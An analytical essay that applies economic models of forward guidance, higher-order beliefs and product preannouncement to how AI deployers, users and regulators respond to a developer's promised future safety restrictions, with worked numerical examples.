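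The loss compounds because each earlier quarter adds a layer of belief. To decide what to spend in quarter 2, a deployer has to predict what others will spend in quarter 3, which depends on whether they expect the restriction. To decide what to spend in quarter 1, it has to predict what others will spend in quarter 2, which depends on what they think everyone else expects. Beliefs about the restriction are first-order beliefs, beliefs about the average first-order belief are second-order, and so on. The response to a promise due in T quarters depends on beliefs up to order T.

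Higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe, also move less. A deployer that has just read the announcement has to allow for others whose beliefs haven't changed, so its estimate of the average belief moves less than its own belief. Its estimate of what others estimate moves even less, because it allows both for people who missed the news and for people who think that others missed it.

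Angeletos and Lian proved this for almost any pattern of private information, provided that γ and α are both positive and nobody learns anything more before date T. When the average first-order belief moves by one unit, the average belief of order h moves by βₕ on average. They showed that βₕ lies between 0 and 1 for every order above the first, and that it falls as h rises. The share of the response that comes from beliefs up to any given order also shrinks as T grows. It follows that the response is weaker than under common knowledge, and that the proportional shortfall grows with T.

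The theorem holds as long as each compliance manager has a roughly correct expectation of how much other companies will spend. Managers don't have to reason through the layers of belief, which are only the analyst's way of working out what that expectation should be. This makes the result much easier to apply than Rubinstein's e-mail game.

### The degree of common knowledge

To get a formula that anyone can compute, Angeletos and Lian worked through a case with normally distributed news. Write z for the part of Θ(T) that the announcement reveals today. Deployer i reads it as

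ωᵢ = z + vᵢ

where vᵢ is its own error in noticing or interpreting the announcement. The errors are independent, so one deployer's mistake says nothing about another's. If σ_z² is the variance of the news and σ_v² the variance of the errors, the degree of common knowledge is

λ = σ_z² / (σ_z² + σ_v²)

A deployer knows that its reading contains some error, so it attributes only a fraction λ of the reading to the news. To estimate the average belief, it multiplies by λ again, and it does the same for each further order of belief, so βₕ equals λ to the power h − 1. λ is 1 when there are no errors and 0.75 when the variance of the news is three times that of the errors. Angeletos and Lian also show that this is mathematically equivalent to a model where each person hears the news with probability λ and otherwise hears nothing, which is why the example above could use a 25% chance of having missed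 it.

For each dollar of the average forecast, today's response is now

(γ + α)(γ + αλ)ᵀ⁻¹

The first factor has no λ because everyone will see the restriction once it is in force. In every earlier quarter, doubt reduces the indirect effect from α to αλ but does not change the direct effect. A group of far-sighted deployers who are unsure what the others know therefore spends like a single, slightly short-sighted deployer.

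With γ at 0.5, α at 0.4 and λ at 0.75, the results for three different delays are:

| Quarters until the restriction (T) | Response under common knowledge | Response with λ = 0.75 | Second as a share of first | Share of common-knowledge response resting on first-order beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.720 | 89% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.461 | 70% | 17% |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.189 | 44% | 2% |

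The last column explains the one before it. More than half of the response at two quarters depends on what deployers themselves expect the developer to do, but almost none of it does at eight quarters. At that point, evidence that each deployer privately believes the promise is of very little use in predicting how much they will spend.

Shortening the delay helps more when deployers are unsure what others know. Cutting T from 8 to 4 raises the response by about half under common knowledge and more than doubles it when λ is 0.75. Angeletos and Lian reached a similar conclusion about government spending in a slump. In the standard model, it is better to announce a stimulus now and deliver it later, but doubt about what others know is a reason to deliver it early.

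The shortfall is much larger when deployers' choices depend more on each other. With γ + α held at 0.9, λ at 0.75 and T at 4, the response is 92% of its common-knowledge value when α is 0.1 and 47% when α is 0.8. An industry whose members share suppliers and standards would respond strongly to a promise if it were common knowledge that they all believed it, but a little doubt about each other's beliefs would remove much of that response.

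### Combining λ with credibility

The formula gives the response per dollar of the average forecast, so the believability of the promise enters separately, through p. Suppose nobody expected a restriction before the announcement and deployers now give it an average probability of 0.6, towards the top of the range of the earlier estimates. The average forecast for quarter 4 is then 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000, and today's spending is 0.6 × $46,080, or about $27,600 per deployer. This is about 42% of the $65,610 that each would spend with full belief and common knowledge.

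Raising p to 1 with λ unchanged would bring spending to $46,080, while raising λ to 1 with p unchanged would bring it to about $39,400. Credibility is therefore the larger problem in this example, but at eight quarters doubt about others causes a larger loss than disbelief.

The average p has to include deployers that never heard the announcement, and an analyst can easily discount for them twice. Suppose three-quarters of deployers heard the announcement and gave it a probability of 0.8, while the rest gave it zero. The average p is then 0.6. An analyst who gets 0.8 from interviews with well-informed deployers needs to multiply it by 0.75, but one who gets 0.6 from a survey of the whole industry does not, because that figure already includes the uninformed deployers. The formula still needs λ in both cases, because λ also measures what the informed deployers think about the others.

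Angeletos and Lian proved that a group without common knowledge responds less to each unit of its forecast than a group with common knowledge, even if its members know more about the policy. A developer that briefs its customers one at a time may raise p a great deal but leave each customer unsure what the others know. The total response can still rise, since p multiplies the whole response, but it will fall short of what one would expect from the private conversations.

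### When others' spending is a reason to hold back

All this assumes that α is positive, but α is negative when deployers' actions are strategic substitutes, as when small deployers wait to rent a large one's system. Deployers' actions may also be substitutes if the engineers who can build identity checks are scarce, because one deployer's spending then raises the price for everyone else.

When γ is 0.5, α is −0.2, λ is 0.75 and T is 2, the response under common knowledge is 0.3², or 0.09. With doubt, it is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2 × 0.75), or 0.105, about 17% more, because deployers who aren't sure that others have heard the news have less reason to leave the work to them. The direct effect alone would be 0.25, so doubt again moves the response towards the direct effect, this time upwards.

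The backward calculation also works with a negative α, but the general theorem assumes a positive one. Angeletos and Lian say in their conclusion that the insight carries over, except that people overreact instead. A regulator would then have the opposite worry, that a loudly publicised commitment could lead each deployer to leave the spending to someone else. A quieter one might produce more safeguards. There is no evidence from AI on which case is more common, and one industry could easily contain both.

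### Why the 90% figure does not carry over

Angeletos and Lian applied their model to a central bank that can't cut interest rates below zero and promises low rates later. They assumed that each person who heard the promise sees a 25% chance that any given other person missed it or doesn't trust it. The promise lost about 90% of its power at a horizon of five years.

The paper presents this calculation only as an illustration. It reports little earlier research to help choose λ, and uses 0.75 to represent a modest amount of doubt. Survey evidence on inflation would support a value closer to 0.5, but according to the paper, that evidence doesn't concern forward guidance directly. The result is also sensitive to how often firms change their prices. In the reported version, a third of firms can do so each quarter, and the promise keeps 10% of its power at five years. If only 15% of firms can,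 it keeps about 30%.

Almost all of the loss comes from two feedback loops in prices. A firm raises its prices when it expects other firms to raise theirs. Higher expected inflation then makes saving less attractive, so households spend more, which pushes prices up again. Each quarter before the policy starts adds another round, so in the standard model a promise's effect grows without limit as the policy's start date moves further into the future. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle because nobody observes such large effects. Because the predicted effect is so large, doubt can reduce it by a large amount.

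Deployers buying verification systems have no such loop. In the running example, the common-knowledge response shrinks with distance and is only 0.12 at twenty quarters. The invented numbers also happen to give a loss of nearly 90% at that horizon, but from a response that was already small. If α were 0.2 and γ 0.7, the loss would be about 66%. Using the central bank's figure here would require showing that deployers depend on each other as closely as prices and spending do in that model. When α is positive, the effect has the same direction as in that model and also grows with time.

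### Why a press release is not a public signal

People may be unsure what others know even when a developer announces a commitment on the front page of its website and every trade publication covers it. Angeletos and Lian distinguish public news in this ordinary sense from a public signal in economic theory, which is common knowledge. Central banks get ample press coverage, but a household can't be confident that other households have read it, or that those who have read it expect anybody else to act.

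People can also read the same sentence differently. In the running example, the restriction covers "high-risk" cybersecurity work. One deployer may think this includes routine scans of a client's own network, and another may not. Both know the published wording, but neither knows how the other reads it. In the model, this works the same way as an error in hearing the news.

In theory, even a tiny gap between nearly public and fully public matters. If people share a perfectly public signal, their higher-order beliefs never fall all the way back to where they started, and some of the indirect effect survives however large T is. If each person reads the signal with even the slightest private error, the response falls towards zero, relative to the common-knowledge response, as T grows. The fall is slow when the error is small. With λ at 0.99, the running example loses only 3% of its response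 at eight quarters, and it would take about 39 years of notice to lose half. A developer therefore doesn't need its announcement to be perfectly public, but it does need to know whether λ is nearer to 0.99 or to 0.5.

Surveys give some evidence of how closely people follow freely available news. Pfäuti (2021), in *Inflation*, used American surveys to estimate attention on a scale from 0 (people ignore inflation surprises) to 1 (they take them fully into account). His main estimate for professional forecasters is 0.70 before 1990 and 0.41 afterwards. For consumers' average forecast, it is 0.75 and 0.31. Other estimation methods give lower numbers but the same decline. Even professional forecasters therefore take in only part of the news about inflation. In Pfäuti's model, low attention makes promises about future interest rates less effective.

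These figures measure how much people themselves take in about inflation. They aren't estimates of λ for AI, which also has to describe what people think others take in. Estimating it for deployers would require asking them what they think other deployers believe. Pfäuti's account of why attention fell does suggest who is likely to follow a developer's announcements. In his model, people are more attentive to something when it varies a lot, its changes last, and it is easy to follow. A security company that depends on one developer's most capable models has good reason to read every notice, while a retailer with a chatbot may reasonably read none unless its account stops working.

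### How the shortfall fades

The theorem assumes that people learn nothing between the announcement and the start date. But they talk to suppliers, notice job advertisements, hear of competitors' plans and receive reminders. Angeletos and Lian couldn't prove the full theorem for every kind of learning, because when beliefs change from quarter to quarter, what a deployer now expects others to believe in quarter 1 differs from what it expects them to believe in quarter 8, and the number of such combinations grows quickly. They did prove it for two common kinds of learning, in which people gradually become aware of the news or receive a new private signal each quarter.

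Learning weakens the effect in two ways. As information accumulates, what people think others believe catches up with what they believe themselves, so the shortfall fades over time after the announcement. Deployers who expect to learn more later also respond more strongly today, because they can count on others being better informed by the time it matters.

The shortfall can also fade without any learning, however. In the running example, suppose λ stays at 0.75. When the announcement is new and the restriction is four quarters away, the response is 70% of its common-knowledge value. Two quarters later it is 89%, only because the date is closer and fewer layers of belief remain. If λ had meanwhile risen to 0.9, the response would be about 96%. To find the effect of learning, one would have to compare promises that are equally far from their due dates but that deployers have known about for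 different lengths of time.

### Other explanations for a weak response

The response to an announcement might be disappointing for reasons unrelated to doubts about who else heard it. Economists have proposed at least three other mechanisms to explain why forward guidance is weak, and each could plausibly affect AI deployers.

People may hear the news but fail to think through its consequences. Farhi and Werning (2019), in *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets*, assume that everyone reasons for only k rounds about how others will react. A level-1 deployer expects the others to carry on as if nothing had happened, a level-2 deployer expects the others to behave like level-1 deployers, and so on. With enough rounds, the result is the same as under common knowledge. Farhi and Werning report that nearly all estimates of k from laboratory experiments with unfamiliar games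 fall between 0 and 3.

In the running example with T at 4, a level-1 deployer responds only to the direct effect and spends $6,250 today. A level-2 deployer spends $26,250 and a level-3 deployer $50,250, compared with $65,610 under common knowledge. A more distant commitment weakens the response, relative to common knowledge, even more than it does with λ at 0.75. A level-2 deployer's response is 80% of the common-knowledge response at two quarters, 40% at four and 7% at eight.

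Farhi and Werning found that limited reasoning has a smaller effect in their simplest economic model, where a change in interest rates four years away has 92% of the effect of a change today, even with level-1 reasoning. When households also run into borrowing limits about 15% of the time each year, the figure falls to about half. Limited reasoning removes the indirect effect and borrowing limits weaken the direct one, so together they reduce the response far more than either does alone. A start-up with six months of cash might be in a similar position. It can't afford to prepare for how a distant rule will affect it directly, and it hasn't thought about how the rule will change the market.

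Gabaix (2020), in *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model*, attributes the weakness to people imagining the future economy as too close to its normal state. An event k quarters away affects their expectations by only m̄ᵏ times as much as it should, where m̄ is between 0 and 1. Such a deployer accepts that the restriction is coming in two years, but still plans as though business then will be much as it is now. The distortion applies to how it sees its own future and everyone else's, so it shrinks both the direct and indirect effects.

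In the running example, this gives a response of m̄ᵀ(γ + α)ᵀ. If m̄ is 0.915, the response is 84% of the common-knowledge value at two quarters, 70% at four and 49% at eight. Doubt about others, with λ at 0.75, gave 89%, 70% and 44% at the same horizons. Researchers could not distinguish the two using any realistic set of spending figures.

A similar overlap exists in macroeconomics. Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung (2023), in *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound*, use a single set of equations, with extra discounting of the future, to represent the models of Gabaix, of Angeletos and Lian, and of two other economists who assume short planning horizons. If one set of equations can represent all of them, we can't tell from economy-wide totals which is right. Showing that people underreact to news doesn't settle it either. Pfäuti and Seyrich (2022), in *A Behavioral Heterogeneous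 Agent New Keynesian Model*, note that households' expectations underreact to news about the economy and take this as consistent with Gabaix's kind of discounting, but it is just as consistent with doubt about what others know.

### Agreement about the policy, disagreement about its meaning

The remaining explanation is that people hear an announcement and believe it, but draw opposite conclusions from it. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low at least until mid-2013, and it later extended the date twice. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of professional forecasters to examine how they reacted. Their disagreement about interest rates one and two years ahead fell to the lowest level since the survey began asking about them. The forecasters had clearly heard the announcement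 and believed it.

The forecasters disagreed about what the announcement meant for the economy. Some raised their forecasts of inflation and consumption, while others cut theirs. To see why, Andrade and colleagues estimated how each forecaster had expected the Federal Reserve to set interest rates in normal times, then calculated the rates that the new economic forecasts would ordinarily imply. The optimists expected rates lower than those, as if they had read the announcement as a promise of extra support. The pessimists expected rates about equal to those or higher, as if they had read it as a warning that the economy was weaker than they had thought.

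In the model that Andrade and colleagues built around this finding, optimists spend more and pessimists spend less, so their responses partly cancel out. Promising a longer period of low rates encourages the optimists but convinces the pessimists that the slump will last longer. Once enough people read the announcement as bad news, extending the promise makes things worse.

An AI developer's announcement could cause the same split, because the developer knows things about its models that outsiders don't. A restriction on cybersecurity work might mean that the developer is serious about safety, that its tests found something frightening, or that it expects trouble with a regulator. Suppose 60% of deployers take it as a promise and raise their spending today by $46,080, while 40% take it as a warning and cut theirs by $30,000 because they decide to build less on this developer's models. Average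 spending rises by only about $15,600. If a survey asked deployers whether the restriction would take effect, they would all agree, so the survey wouldn't reveal the split. These figures ignore how deployers react to each other, and the parallel with monetary policy is inferred from one American episode. But the problem seems likelier for AI developers than for central banks, because a central bank bases its view of the economy largely on published statistics, while a developer bases its view of its unreleased models on private tests.

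### Evidence that would separate them

Total spending can't distinguish these explanations, but more detailed evidence could, such as a comparison with a deployer whose costs and customers don't depend on other deployers, so that α is zero. If that deployer believes the promise, doubt about others and limited reasoning shouldn't weaken its response, but discounting of distant events should weaken it as much as any other deployer's.

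When α is negative, doubt about others can raise the response: with γ at 0.5, α at −0.2 and T at 2, it rises from 0.09 to 0.105. Discounting with m̄ at 0.915 instead lowers the response from 0.09 to about 0.075. Limited reasoning can raise or lower it. A level-1 deployer's response is 0.25, while a level-2 deployer's is 0.05 because the level-2 deployer expects everyone else to overspend and so holds back too much.

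Timing gives a further test, again comparing promises that are equally distant but not equally old:

| Explanation | Response if α is zero | Response if α is negative | Shortfall as people have longer to absorb the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about what others know | Full | Too strong | Fades |
| Too few rounds of reasoning | Full | Too strong or too weak | Stays, unless people learn to reason further |
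| Discounting of distant events | Too weak | Too weak | Stays |

Angeletos and Lian claim that their theory explains timing better than its rivals do. It predicts that people's forecasts catch up with an economic shock as time passes, and surveys show this happening. In the versions of the rival theories that Angeletos and Lian discuss, the underreaction doesn't fade with time since the shock. Gabaix accepts that the people in his model never reach the rational view. This is a fair objection to both rivals for ordinary economic shocks, which people experience repeatedly. It is weaker for a kind of announcement that deployers have seen only a few times, since they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

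Farhi and Werning have a good counterargument. Central banks' promises show up quickly and fully in bond prices, which suggests that investors notice them. If inattention were the problem, they argue, bond prices would respond weakly too. Angeletos and Lian can reply that they measure the shortfall relative to the change in expected interest rates, so inflation and spending could fall short even when those expectations move a lot. Household spending also depends mostly on people who don't trade bonds. Still, the forecasters that Andrade and colleagues studied disagreed even though they had certainly noticed the announcement. Among people who follow the news closely, disagreement about what an announcement means looks at least as important as doubt about who heard it.

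For AI, the closest equivalent to a bond price would be a prediction market, or a repeated survey, on whether the restriction will start on time. If that forecast moves sharply but deployers' spending doesn't, they probably haven't missed the announcement. Asking the same deployers three more questions would then help identify the cause: whether they think other deployers expect the restriction, how much they expect those deployers to spend, and what they think the announcement reveals about the developer's models. If they think few others expect the restriction, that would suggest doubt about what others expect. Deployers who are sure that everyone has heard, but expect nobody to change their plans, are probably not thinking far enough ahead. Widely varying answers about the models would suggest a disagreement that more publicity for the start date would not resolve.

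## How users and deployers change what they do now

Besides spending more on verification, deployers may respond to an announcement by putting off adopting the developer's model until the safer version arrives, as individual users may too. Or they may rely on the promised safeguard and cancel their own, in which case a more credible promise leaves them with less protection today. Economists have studied waiting mostly through product launches, and reliance through models in which two companies share the work of making a product safe. Very little of this research observed people using AI, so what follows about AI is inference unless stated otherwise.

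### Waiting for the safer product

Computer companies have long announced products well before they could sell them. The industry calls those that arrive very late or never "vaporware". Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, model a buyer's choice over two periods. The buyer can use the existing product in both periods and gain w in each, or go without in the first and have the new product in the second. If the new product is worth s more than the old one, the buyer gains 2w by buying now and w + s by waiting, and so waits if s is larger than w.

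In an invented example, a hospital would gain $20,000 from using a developer's present model until the next one is due. The next model will be worth an extra $40,000 to the hospital if it comes with a promised privacy safeguard, and an extra $5,000 if it doesn't. If the hospital thinks the safeguard will come with probability p, the expected extra value is $5,000 + $35,000p. The hospital waits if this is more than $20,000, which requires p to be above about 0.43.

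Choi and colleagues assume that nobody buys now and switches later, which is reasonable for a hospital that would have to rewrite its software and retrain its staff but hardly fits somebody with a monthly subscription. If switching costs the hospital $25,000, it can adopt now and switch only if the safeguard arrives, which is worth 40 + 15p. Waiting is worth 25 + 35p, so with this option the hospital waits only if p is above 0.75. If switching costs $20,000 or less, waiting is never better. Waiting is therefore probably much more common among deployers that build a model deep into their systems than among individual subscribers.

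Some people think the current model does them more harm than good and will avoid it until the safeguard is in place, whatever the developer announces. Their staying away is therefore not a response to the promise. By contrast, users whose own work the safeguard will restrict have a reason to do that work before it takes effect.

Anyone who waits also has to allow for delay. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2003) reports figures that Bayus, Jain and Rao collected on 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Only about half shipped within three months of the announced date, and more than a fifth took over nine months. If the hospital expects to wait three months but sees a one-in-five chance of waiting nine, its expected cost of waiting rises from $20,000 to $28,000. If it cannot switch, it would then need p to be above 0.66 instead of 0.43. A hospital that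 could stop waiting halfway would lose less. Software delays from the 1980s and 1990s are only a rough guide to how late AI safeguards will be.

Bayus, Jain and Rao argued that companies made some of the false announcements to discourage competitors from developing rival products. A developer's safety announcement may likewise be meant for people other than its customers.

### How some buyers' waiting affects the rest

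Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. The first people to adopt a new, incompatible technology lose the most from having few compatible users, so a market can stay with the old technology for too long, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. A market can also switch too readily, because early adopters needn't consider the users they leave stranded on the old technology. Announcing the new product early can determine whether the market switches, because buyers who wait for it don't add to the number of people using the old one.

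This can happen without any deception. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) points out that all the announcements in Farrell and Saloner's model are true and that buyers are right to believe them. Buyers who wait benefit from the announcement. Choi and colleagues explain that the losers are existing owners and later buyers who would have preferred the old technology. Farrell and Saloner conclude that an announcement could raise or lower overall welfare.

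AI models have something like this property, because popular ones attract consultants, add-on software and trained staff. Suppose one developer already offers adequate identity checks and a larger one promises better checks next year. If enough deployers wait for the larger developer, the first may lose the customers it needs to keep offering its checks, even if the promise is honest.

Levy's own model predicts the opposite for safeguards that arrive as updates. The model has two companies selling equally good products, one of which will later release an upgrade compatible with its present product. In the equilibrium Levy works through, the companies split the market until the period just before the upgrade. Then every new customer joins the company about to upgrade, to be in the larger network when the upgrade arrives. Levy notes that many other equilibria exist, because the outcome depends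 heavily on what customers expect each other to do.

Developers usually run their models on their own computers, so they can add a safeguard without customers having to reinstall anything. A cautious subscriber might therefore sign up sooner because a safeguard has been promised, while a hospital that would have to test and approve each new model might wait. Total sign-ups could stay flat even though the promise changed both decisions.

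### What buyers did about DIVX

There is some evidence that real buyers have waited. The first DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On 8 September that year Circuit City, the leading American electronics retailer, announced a partly incompatible system called DIVX. Customers would pay $4 to $5 to watch a disc for 48 hours, and ordinary DVD players couldn't play the discs. Circuit City gave no firm launch date, and DIVX took about a year to reach the shops.

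Dranove and Gandal examined monthly sales of DVD players from April 1997 to June 2000. Sales dipped in the autumn of 1997, just after the announcement, and people on internet forums wrote that they would wait to see which format won. Dranove and Gandal conclude that the data are "generally consistent" with the announcement having temporarily slowed DVD adoption.

The effect didn't last. In January 1998 Circuit City demonstrated a prototype but said that test sales would not start until the summer, and talk of a format war died down. When the company abandoned DIVX in June 1999, DVD sales did not jump. By then manufacturers had shipped at least 1.9 million DVD players, compared with at most 165,000 DIVX players.

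This evidence comes from one dip in one market, and the figures record sales from manufacturers to dealers, so some of the caution may have been the dealers' rather than the public's. Buyers also weren't waiting for a safer product. The episode is still better evidence than an opinion poll because it shows what people bought. It also suggests that a promise with no date holds buyers back only until they work out how long they would have to wait.

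### Which announcements buyers should believe

In the model of Choi and colleagues, a company always wants customers to wait for its product, so a single announcement carries no information. If the company will launch a second product later, its announcement can be partly informative. Companies with strong research departments admit when their first product is weak, because they expect the next one to be good and want to be believed when they announce it, while companies below a certain level of ability lie. Customers discount the announcements accordingly and still benefit from them on balance.

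Levy found that a company whose upgrade is late gains most from announcing an early date if customers expect the company to be truthful. He therefore describes successful vaporware as cashing in a reputation.

Investors seem to make this kind of distinction. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) compared product announcements with share price movements. Investors valued announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored those that a company could easily take back. Because investors are specialists with money at stake, a large bank's procurement department might behave like them, but a small business reading a product notice probably wouldn't.

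### Preparing in stages

The deployer in the running example builds its verification system now if p is above 0.4. Few real projects are a single purchase, though. Suppose that $40,000 of the $200,000 pays for design work and an option with a supplier, and that the deployer can then start the rest when the developer confirms its plan and still finish on time. In thousands of dollars, the expected cost of preparing in stages is 40 + 160p, and the expected cost of waiting without preparing is 500p, so starting the first stage is cheaper once p is above about 0.12.

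Staged preparation is also cheaper than building everything now, unless the deployer is certain that the restriction will start. But staged preparation depends on the developer confirming the plan early enough for the deployer to finish the work. If the remaining work takes three months and the developer confirms one month ahead, the first $40,000 buys very little, and the deployer must again choose between building everything now and waiting.

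Deployers are therefore likely to start with steps that require little money or effort, such as meeting a supplier or adding a clause to a contract. These steps are weak evidence that a deployer believes the promise, since they can make sense even if it thinks the promise will probably fail. A signed order for the whole system is much stronger evidence of belief.

Even a signed order may have been placed for reasons unrelated to the developer's promise. Logs can help a deployer settle disputes with customers or satisfy an auditor, whatever the developer does. If the system would be worth $100,000 to the deployer anyway, the net cost of building it is $100,000, and the deployer builds once p is above 0.2. Deployers in regulated industries could therefore prepare early without trusting the developer much, and an analyst could easily mistake this for confidence in the promise.

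### Relying on the developer's safeguard

In the running example, the promise creates work for the deployer, so the deployer prepares more when it finds the promise more credible. The effect reverses when the developer promises to do something the deployer would otherwise have done itself.

Suppose that a developer has promised a filter against malicious requests. A deployer can pay $10,000 for a filter of its own that will be ready on the same day. Its own filter will save it $30,000 if the developer defaults. If the developer delivers, the two filters mostly catch the same requests, so the deployer's own saves only $6,000. In thousands of dollars, its expected benefit is

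30(1 − p) + 6p = 30 − 24p

When p is above 0.83, a deployer expects the filter to save less than the $10,000 it costs to build. At p = 0.9, the expected saving is $8,400, so the deployer skips the filter and is $1,600 better off on average.

Suppose 1,000 deployers make the same calculation. If the developer delivers, each saves a net $4,000, or $4 million in total. If it defaults, each is $20,000 worse off than if it had built, or $20 million in total. None of them has made a mistake, since a 90% chance of saving $4,000 outweighs a 10% chance of losing $20,000. But if the developer defaults, they all lose money at once, because they all relied on it. An insurer that covered many of them couldn't count on only a few having losses at the same time.

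The deployers also don't count harm to other people when they decide whether to build the filter. If a default would cost each unprotected deployer's customers a further $15,000, then the filter is worth building for any p up to 0.90 once those losses are included. Deployers who count only their own losses skip it when p is above 0.83.

A default that affects every deployer might also cost each one more than an isolated default. If all 1,000 need a filter at once and suppliers can install only 200 a quarter, the last customers wait more than a year. If this raises the loss from a default to $50,000, a deployer that expects the others to skip the filter should build its own unless p is above 0.91. At a p of 0.87, a deployer would skip the filter if most others were building one, but would build it if most were skipping, so probably some will build and others won't. The deployers' choices are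 strategic substitutes, and a deployer that doesn't consider what the others are doing will tend to rely too much on the commitment.

Relying on a promise can also make it less likely to be kept. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking a partner's conduct less often, and models users and AI companies whose strategies spread when they succeed. Its main finding is that users who trust completely allow companies to shift more and more risk onto them. Keeping checking easy gives companies a reason to behave well. In the filter example, a deployer that cancels its own filter may also lose the records it would have used to detect a weak filter from the developer. If deployers' checks helped keep p at 0.9, and p would fall to 0.8 without them, skipping the filter no longer makes sense once every deployer does it.

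### When the developer and deployer share the work

Whether a deployer really will do less depends on what its own effort adds. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that brings a product to a safety level β₀ and a deployer that raises it to β₁. Safety brings in revenue of rβ₁, of which the developer gets a share δ. The developer's cost is c₀β₀² and the deployer's is c₁(β₁ − β₀)², so each further improvement costs more than the last. With no legal minimum, the deployer chooses

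β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)r / 2c₁

The amount of safety the deployer adds doesn't depend on β₀, the safety of the developer's model. If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the developer and deployer split revenue equally, the deployer adds 0.25 however much the developer has done. Making the model safer therefore makes the finished product safer by the same amount.

This changes if a law sets a minimum safety level for the finished product above what the deployer would choose. With a minimum of 0.8, the deployer adds 0.55 when the developer supplies 0.25, and 0.35 when the developer supplies 0.45. The finished product is at 0.8 in both cases, so the developer's extra effort only saves the deployer money.

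The deployer in this model sees what the developer has done before it acts. A deployer responding to an announcement has to act before the developer does, so applying the model to promises extends it. If the developer promises 0.45 and the deployer, relying on that, adds 0.35, but the developer delivers only 0.25, the product ends up at 0.60 and breaks the law.

The model by Laufer and colleagues and the filter example give different results because they value a second layer of protection differently. In the model, each unit of safety earns the same revenue however much there is already. In the example, a second filter is worth much less once the first exists. A deployer can tell which case it is in by checking how much the protections overlap. Two filters that look for the same malicious requests overlap heavily, while a developer's identity check replaces little of what a deployer's usage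 log does. The promises likely to displace existing protection are those that overlap with it or help a deployer reach a fixed legal target.

The developer may also rely on the deployer. Without regulation, each side in the numerical example contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If a law then requires 0.49 of the deployer and nothing of the developer, the developer can contribute nothing, because the deployer still finds it just worthwhile to reach 0.49 alone. Safety falls slightly, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the deployer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum on deployers has this perverse effect whenever the two sides share revenue and their costs take this form. A deployer that publicly takes on a safety duty therefore has reason to check whether the developer weakens or abandons its own promise.

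Minimum safety requirements for both the developer and the deployer can benefit both. If the developer must supply 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each side's profit rises to 0.25. An informal agreement wouldn't achieve this. Once the developer had supplied 0.5, the deployer could raise its profit to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, and the developer, foreseeing this, wouldn't supply 0.5. In this model both would give up some profit to be bound, so deployers have a commercial reason to want a contract that includes the developer's safety promise and their own.

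### Users who look at the regulator

Most individual users can't inspect a filter or negotiate a contract. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users who decide only whether to adopt an AI system. A user gains b from a safe system and εb from an unsafe one, where ε is negative if an unsafe system is worse than none. If a share y of developers build safely, the user does better by adopting when

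y + ε(1 − y) > 0

When ε is positive, people will use the AI even if no developer is safe. Someone who wants help with birthday poems will sign up anyway, so a safety promise can't change that decision. When ε is −1, people will use the AI only if more than half of developers are safe, and when it is −4, only if more than four-fifths are. If we replace y, the share of developers who are safe, with p, which Alalawi and colleagues don't do, the promise matters only to users who face a serious loss and were already close to their threshold.

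In the basic version of the model, regulators save money by not enforcing the rules. Developers then cut corners, and users who would lose from an unsafe system don't adopt it. Alalawi and colleagues next let users see the regulator's reputation and adopt only if it is good. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people adopt AI, so a regulator with a bad reputation loses its income. In simulations where funding was worth 4 and enforcement cost 0.5, trust and safe development could emerge. When enforcement cost 5, they did not emerge for risky systems, and cautious users adopted fewer systems that would have been worth using even if unsafe.

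These users don't know the individual developer's record and hear no announcements, so the model can't show how they would respond to a promise. It does suggest that careful users might respond more to news that someone competent will check the safeguard than to the developer's own assurance. Alalawi and colleagues call for real-world tests of their predictions. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the same game, which may be informative about them but isn't evidence of how people behave.

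### What AI users and customers have actually done

No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people told about a promised AI safeguard with people told nothing, so there are no effect sizes to report. Such an experiment would need to record what people do as well as how much they say they trust the company, because someone who reads about a coming safeguard may rate the company higher and still use its product exactly as before. Based on the definition in *Trust or Check?*, a better measure would be whether people check the system's work less often.

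Records of how real customers respond are also hard to find. OpenAI announced planned protections for teenagers in 2025 and planned restrictions on the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model in August and September 2026. There seem to be no public figures on what users or deployers did in response to either announcement.

Overall usage figures wouldn't show why people changed their behavior. If teenagers used ChatGPT less after the 2025 notice, their parents might have been waiting for the protections, or the notice might have alarmed them. Sign-ups for Astra would reflect both interest in a new model and reactions to the restriction, and security specialists and ordinary customers would have reacted for different reasons.

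OpenAI's passkey requirement for its cyber programme would be easier to study, because it applied to a known group and had a fixed deadline. Researchers could use the dates on which members registered their keys to see who prepared early and who waited until the last week. They would have to ask the organisations whether they had dropped any of their own safeguards in the meantime, since the dates wouldn't reveal this.

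## How regulators respond: waiting, legislating or enforcing the promise

A regulator may need to have much more confidence in a promise than a deployer does. The deployer in the running example should build once p, the credibility of the promise, exceeds 0.4. The regulator must weigh harm to the public, and a law passed today would reduce that harm whether or not the developer keeps its word.

Suppose, in invented units, that the law costs 20 and leaves an expected harm of 20, for a total of 40. If the regulator waits, the harm is 30 if the developer keeps its promise and 100 if it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is

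30p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 70p

This is 40 or less only if p is at least 0.86. The earlier estimates of p for the dated promise were 0.48, or 0.69 if the developer had already kept a costly promise. At either estimate, the deployer should prepare for the restriction and the regulator should legislate anyway.

### Acting quickly after a breach

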